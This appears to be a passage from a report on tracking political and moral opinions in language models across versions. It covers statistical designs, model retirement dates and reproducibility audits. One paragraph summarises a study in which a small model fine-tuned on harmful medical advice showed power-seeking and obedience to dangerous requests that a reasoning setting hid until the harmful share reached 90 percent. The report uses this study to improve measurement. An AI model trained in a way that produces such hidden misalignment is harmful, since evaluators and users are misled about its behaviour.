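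*Navigating the digital spectrum* shows how large this effect can be. When its researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it chose a "strongly" option on 21 percent of economic statements, down from 61 percent. The share of answers on the left-wing side fell only from 71 to 64 percent. Reporting the direction and strength of answers separately would show which had changed between versions.

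A shift away from the centre can also be misleading. The smallest model in that study, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero on both axes, but its answers leaned left or right about as often as random answers would. Larger models scored further left partly because they responded more consistently to the statements' content. If a company replaces a weak model with a stronger one, the new score may show a political lean that the old model could not express reliably.

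Newer versions may also decline different questions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 chose an option even less often than the June one. Suppose an old version scores −6 on each of the five most divisive statements in a test and −2 on each of the other five, for an average of −4. A new version declines the first five and answers the rest as before, so its average is −2. Comparing only the statements that both versions answered would correctly show no change, but it would leave out the most divisive topics.

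Models from different years also differ in reasoning, since GPT-3.5 had no reasoning mode and many newer models do. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, then tested it for behaviour such as seeking power or obeying dangerous requests. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning on they looked normal until that share reached 90 percent. The study did not cover political opinions, but it shows that a reasoning setting can hide a change in a model. Researchers comparing two versions should therefore test both with reasoning off as well as on, where the models allow it.

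A model may have seen the test during training. The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001 with little revision, and papers have published its statements alongside many models' scores. OpenAI mentions the test in its work on political bias. None of the studies discussed here shows that a developer trained a model to score better on it, but a more centrist score on a familiar test is weak evidence that a newer model has become more neutral in general. Researchers could check by writing new statements on the same issues. If a newer model looked centrist only on the original statements, familiarity would be a likely explanation.

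The test also dates from 2001, so some of its statements may no longer divide people, and it leaves out newer disputes. The test's centre was never an average of public opinion, so a score nearer zero does not mean that a model has moved closer to today's voters.

### When the panel changes

Readers often look for a trend by comparing an old paper's average score with a new one's. In the invented example below, no model changes its score between 2023 and 2026, but the two studies test different models.

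| Model | Score in both years | In the 2023 study? | In the 2026 study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | −5 | Yes | No |
| R | −4 | Yes | Yes |
| S | −3 | No | Yes |
| T | +1 | No | Yes |
| **Study average** | | **−5** | **−3** |

The average moves two points to the right only because the newer study drops Q and adds S and T. The two models in both studies, P and R, average −5 each time. A changing panel can also hide a real trend. If every model had moved two points to the left by 2026, the average in both studies would have been −5.

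Real panels can produce shifts of this kind. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8. Adding Grok to the other seven lowers the average by 3 to 6 points, and adding it to any three of them would lower it by 7 to 12. Early studies could not include Grok and many recent ones do, so comparing their averages might show a shift to the right even if no other model had changed.

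Two papers can report different results even when both list the model as GPT-3.5. Weber and colleagues' average for it is 3.8 points from the nearer of the two positions that Röttger and colleagues published. Some of this gap may be a real shift towards the centre between the March and November 2023 snapshots, in line with Liu and colleagues' finding, but the two teams also used different prompts.

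### Designs that allow a comparison

To measure change, researchers need to ask the same questions each time, and some questions stay comparable for longer than others. Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should be stable from questions whose answers might reflect election news, and added 32 questions from standard benchmarks. If answers to the stable questions change, the cause is more likely to be the model or the researchers' software than events in the world.

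Researchers should put those questions to the old and new versions in several wordings and calculate the shift separately for each wording. With $W$ wordings, an average shift $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s_d$ between the shifts, the 95 percent interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

Suppose ten wordings give an average shift of 1.2 points to the right. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.9, which is good evidence of a real change. If the standard deviation is 2, it runs from −0.2 to 2.6, and the change might be zero.

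Before testing for change, researchers can check whether their method finds differences when nothing has changed. Kaplan did this by comparing two independent sets of answers from the same model. Any differences between them indicate how large a shift must be to count as a real change. He wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question only once in the statistics, because answers to paraphrases tend to be similar. His method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. He also reported how large a change could have gone unnoticed, which studies that report "no change" often leave out.

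Researchers should test the old and new versions of a model in the same week, before the developer shuts the old one down. They can then measure change across a series of versions by adding up the change at each step. The error in the total grows with each step, but more slowly than the number of steps. If each step has an independent standard error of 0.3 points, the total change over four steps has a standard error of $0.3\sqrt{4} = 0.6$ points.

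An unchanged open-weight model makes a useful control if researchers give it the same test each time. If its scores change by more than the usual noise, something in the prompts, the software or the scoring must have changed. Such a control would have helped to explain why models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted together on 3 September 2024. Finding the cause and repeating the test is safer than subtracting the control's shift from the other models' shifts, because a new prompt can push two models in opposite directions.

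Each answer also needs a dated record with the exact model identifier, the access route, the settings and the full prompt. Chatbot websites rarely show an exact identifier, so researchers have to test them often enough to notice a change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends repeating tests, for example every day or week, because researchers cannot go back and test last month's chatbot. Asking a chatbot about itself is not a reliable way to detect a change. In Vasilyev's study, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training date when its behaviour changed, but Claude Opus 5 gave the same date throughout.

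Researchers should keep the original answers as well as the scores. When a language model judges open-ended answers, a newer version may later replace that judge. A researcher in 2028 who had the original answers from 2024 and 2026 could score them all with the same judge, and so would not mistake a change of judge for a change in the models' opinions.

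## Can a study be repeated after its model is withdrawn?

A researcher who doubts an old result will want to ask the same model the same questions. If the model is closed, they can do this only while the developer, or another company licensed to host it, keeps it running.

### How a company retires a model

OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model has one but is still available, and a model that has been shut down is no longer available through the standard API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including the chat variants that a researcher studying ChatGPT might choose. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns.

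According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service, so a model retired from Anthropic's own API may still be available there.

A provider can also remove a setting while the model is still available. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. To repeat a Claude Opus 4.6 study at temperature zero, a researcher now has to request an older version of the API.

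The table gives the end dates for some of the models used in the opinion studies and related research discussed earlier. The dates come from the two companies' retirement pages and from the list that Dong and colleagues compiled for their audit of computational linguistics papers.

| Study | One closed model it tested | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Motoki and colleagues, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 |
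| Weber and colleagues, 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 |
| Motoki and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| Röttger and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 snapshot | 28 September 2026 (as scheduled in July) |
| *Political Bias Audits*, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| Marks and Vollberg, 2026 | gpt-5-nano | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) |

*Political Bias Audits* appeared in April 2026, and one of the models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was withdrawn about seven months later. The companies plan to withdraw its other three closed models by mid-January 2027. After that, only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, which have open weights, will still be available, and the paper's identifier for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show which version was tested.

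### Running the experiment again or testing the claim elsewhere

The Association for Computing Machinery says that an independent group reproduces a result when it gets the same result with the original authors' materials, and replicates it when it gets the same result with its own. Other fields use the two words differently, and some reverse them. For research on language models, a more useful distinction is between re-running the same experiment on the same model and testing the same claim on another model.

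After a model is withdrawn, researchers can't re-run the original experiment, but they can still give the same test to a newer model. How useful that is depends on the claim. A test of GPT-6 can't confirm or refute a paper's conclusion that GPT-3.5 leaned left. It is relevant to the claim that language models lean left, and probably more informative than another run of GPT-3.5. But if GPT-6 leans right, researchers can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the two models differ. Re-running the original experiment could help to settle that.

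### How many papers have lost a model

Dong and colleagues matched the closed models in their sample of 74,029 papers to official retirement dates from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the models' retirement status on 24 June 2026 for the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from those companies.

| Closed models in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one deprecated or shut down | 14,723 | 71.6% |
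| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The number of papers that studied a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. For the 1,348 papers in the last row, nobody can re-run any of the experiments on those companies' closed models through an official service. Many of the other papers can be repeated only in part.

The true shares are probably higher. Dong and colleagues could not date 28 percent of mentions, often because the paper said only "ChatGPT", and they counted none of those as retired. They also left out the retirement dates of other companies' closed models, such as xAI's. Only 14 percent of the 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, but the researchers could date many of the rest because a family name such as "GPT-4" narrows down the possible versions.

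The figures are also out of date. OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots on the list to shut down on 23 October 2026. All 12 Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested some version of GPT-3.5. If OpenAI kept to its schedule, those tests can no longer be re-run through its standard API.

Assigning a model's withdrawal date by its family name can also put individual papers in the wrong group. This works best when a company retires a whole family at once, but OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 seven months before the date it had set for shutting down the June 2023 snapshot.

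The audit's counts all cover language research in general, so these figures don't show what share of opinion studies used a model that has since been withdrawn. A finding may still be correct after its model is withdrawn, but there is one fewer way to check it.

### Re-running 18 software engineering studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat published experiments that used OpenAI's models (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, 2025). Of 85 articles from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, 69 used an OpenAI model, and 18 of those 69 seemed to provide complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

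The researchers ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until it had cost about 500 dollars. They calculated a 95 percent interval from their own results and checked whether the published figures fell inside it. They could reproduce two of the studies only in part, and could not reproduce the other three.

One of the failures shows why the exact version matters. The original article reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of Python programs into other programming languages, but 15 repeats gave an interval of 45.6 to 55.3 percent. The article had not named a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues used the one from June 2023. The gap could come from a different snapshot, a change in how OpenAI ran the model, or something in the rebuilt software.

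Even a successful repeat can be weak evidence. When a study of GPT-3.5's ability to find security flaws was repeated, two thirds of the original results fell within the new intervals. But one measure of accuracy ranged from 50 to 82 percent across the 30 new runs, so a wide range of published figures would have counted as a match.

The table shows the problems that the researchers met in the 18 studies. A study can appear in more than one row.

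| Problem | Studies |
|---|---|
| Missing files or scripts | 6 |
| Unclear or conflicting versions of other software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Withdrawn models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not run | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| A withdrawn outside service | 1 |

Withdrawn models were a common problem, but most of the 18 studies would still have had other faults if OpenAI had kept every old model online. Of the full set of 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data, and eight didn't name the model they used.

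Dong and colleagues say Angermeir and colleagues showed that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. This overstates the scope of the result, since only 69 of the articles used those models and Angermeir and colleagues managed to run only five. They also didn't ask the original authors for help, because they thought it could introduce bias and wanted to repeat the studies independently.

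Opinion studies should be easier to repeat because a questionnaire with 62 statements needs far less code than a program that translates software. An outsider can rewrite the questionnaire's code from a clear description, but the model is harder to replace.

### Repeating a moral dilemma without one of the models

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not. A utilitarian judges an action by its total consequences and would sacrifice one person to save five. They tested the models on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path.

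Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study in March 2026 in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, after OpenAI had withdrawn o1-mini. He could re-run the GPT-4o half on the same snapshot, but he had to replace o1-mini with its closest successor, o3-mini. He also added o3, another reasoning model, and GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model.

With the original prompt, the trolley result looked much the same as before. GPT-4o chose to pull the lever in 30.3 percent of 1,000 replies, compared with 41.5 percent in the first study. The reasoning models chose to pull it far more often, with o1-mini doing so in 99.2 percent of replies in the first study and o3-mini in 100 percent in the repeat.

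Himmelreich then changed the prompt. The original included the statement "You know the Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?" One new version described the situation in full. Another used the question of whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". The table shows the percentage of utilitarian answers among 100 replies for each combination.

| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
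|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Either new wording nearly eliminated the difference between the two kinds of model on the trolley problem. GPT-4o had scored low on the original prompt mainly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of its replies, and the rest were split between yes and no. Himmelreich concludes that the original study had measured GPT-4o's reaction to being asked for advice, not a moral position. An exact re-run would not have shown this, because the original prompt still produced the original pattern.

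The footbridge result partly held. The reasoning models gave utilitarian answers more often than GPT-4o under every wording, but GPT-4o mini gave them most often when asked what was permissible.

The loss of o1-mini matters most for the footbridge dilemma. With the original prompt, o1-mini endorsed pushing the person in 40.1 percent of replies. Its successor did so in 3.4 percent and refused to answer in 88.5 percent. Nobody can now use OpenAI's standard API to test whether o1-mini would endorse pushing as often under the new wordings.

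A successor can be a poor substitute in other research too. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had language models answer a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. In eight of ten product lines, the newest model resembled the real employees less than an earlier one did, and in five of those the drop was larger than the noise.

Even the half of Himmelreich's study that used the same snapshot was not an exact repeat. GPT-4o's share of utilitarian answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30.3 percent on 5 March to 14 percent on 14 March. With 1,000 replies on the first date and 100 on the second, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's API returns a code with each reply, called a system fingerprint, that identifies the set-up behind it,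 but he had not saved these codes.

Soon it will not be possible to run the repeat again either. OpenAI had scheduled o3-mini to be withdrawn in October 2026, and o3 follows on 11 December and the two GPT-4o models on 14 January 2027, ten months after Himmelreich collected his data.

### What researchers can save

An exact snapshot name is easy to record and lets later researchers check whether a re-run is possible. Papers should also give the host and the date, because retirement dates differ between hosts, and Dong and colleagues warn that some intermediaries serve a different model from the one they advertise. After the model is shut down, the name still identifies what the study tested but doesn't give researchers access to it.

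Saved answers can still be useful after a model is withdrawn. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a scoring error in their earlier audit. They had reversed people's answers to negatively worded statements but not the models' answers. Because they had kept the answers, they could correct the scores of 36 models without running any of them again. The main conclusion held, but the order of the models changed.

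Himmelreich's saved replies allowed a similar check. Under a stricter definition of refusal, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the trolley problem rose from 13.7 to 43.6 percent, but the shares of yes and no answers stayed the same, so the definition could not explain why GPT-4o had given more utilitarian answers in the first study.

Saved replies cannot show how a withdrawn model would have answered a new question. Even a complete archive of o1-mini's replies to the original prompt would not include its reply to the "permissible" version. Researchers who expect a model to be withdrawn should therefore test several wordings while they can and save all the replies, including refusals.

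#### Adding an open-weight model

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers studying a closed model also include an open-weight model as a baseline and report how far the two agree, so that "at least part of the study can be fully replicated" later. It gives preference to open-weight models whose developers also release the training code and enough information about the training data to build a similar model.

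This is a recommendation, not a requirement. Baltes and colleagues accept that a second model may be impractical in an experiment with human participants, or when researchers observe people using a particular commercial tool. They also acknowledge that large open-weight models need expensive hardware and are harder to set up than an API.

Suppose a study in 2026 gives a closed model a political score of −4 and an open-weight model a score of −3. In 2029, after the closed model has been withdrawn, another team repeats the study on the open-weight model and gets −3 again. The matching score suggests that the published prompts, code and scoring work as described, but it is not direct evidence that the closed model scored −4. If the new score were different, the team would have reason to look for a fault in the procedure, but it would not learn what the closed model's score should have been.

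An open-weight model is most useful when the claim is about a method or about models in general. If a paper is about what ChatGPT told voters in 2026, readers care about ChatGPT's answers, and repeating the open-weight part of the study can't reproduce them.

#### Planning for the shutdown

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist with twelve items. Six apply to every model, including its exact version, the date of access, the prompts and the number of runs. Two more apply to models that researchers run themselves and cover the hardware and the exact software set-up. The remaining four are for models that researchers reach through a company's servers:

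- the platform and how the researchers used it, including any memory or web search
- whether the version is still available, and its retirement date if the company has announced one
- what others will be able to repeat after the retirement
- the number of requests and their approximate cost

Authors can meet the third of these items by releasing the raw answers, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting its results, or by stating that exact replication will be impossible. Dong and colleagues compared their list with four existing checklists, including GUIDE-LLM, and none covered a model's retirement date or plans for after it.

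The checklist would make authors think about a model's retirement before it happens, but they could complete it by saying they have no workaround. Dong and colleagues also want reviewers to treat the items as things to report, not as grounds for rejection. It is unknown whether the checklist would change what authors do, but evidence from an existing quality label is discouraging. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the articles with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

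### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*). On its current retirement page, the company repeats its commitment to long-term preservation and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date.

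OpenAI's retirement page doesn't include a promise to preserve model weights. OpenAI says there that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity through the sales team, and it doesn't list a price. This may be useful to a company with a product to maintain, but few researchers who want to repeat one questionnaire could count on it.

Preserving a model's weights makes future access possible, but outsiders can't question a model that is only in storage. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. In the discussion under *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them continuously. The first commenter thought most of the cost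 came from serving millions of users. If that is right, a company could afford to open its old models to researchers for a few days each year, since even thousands of survey questions would add little load by comparison. If the main cost is keeping old software and hardware working together, occasional access would save much less.

A chatbot also depends on hidden instructions, filters and routing, which restoring the model's weights would not bring back. To repeat a study of the chatbot, researchers would need the company to preserve those parts too and record when each one changed.
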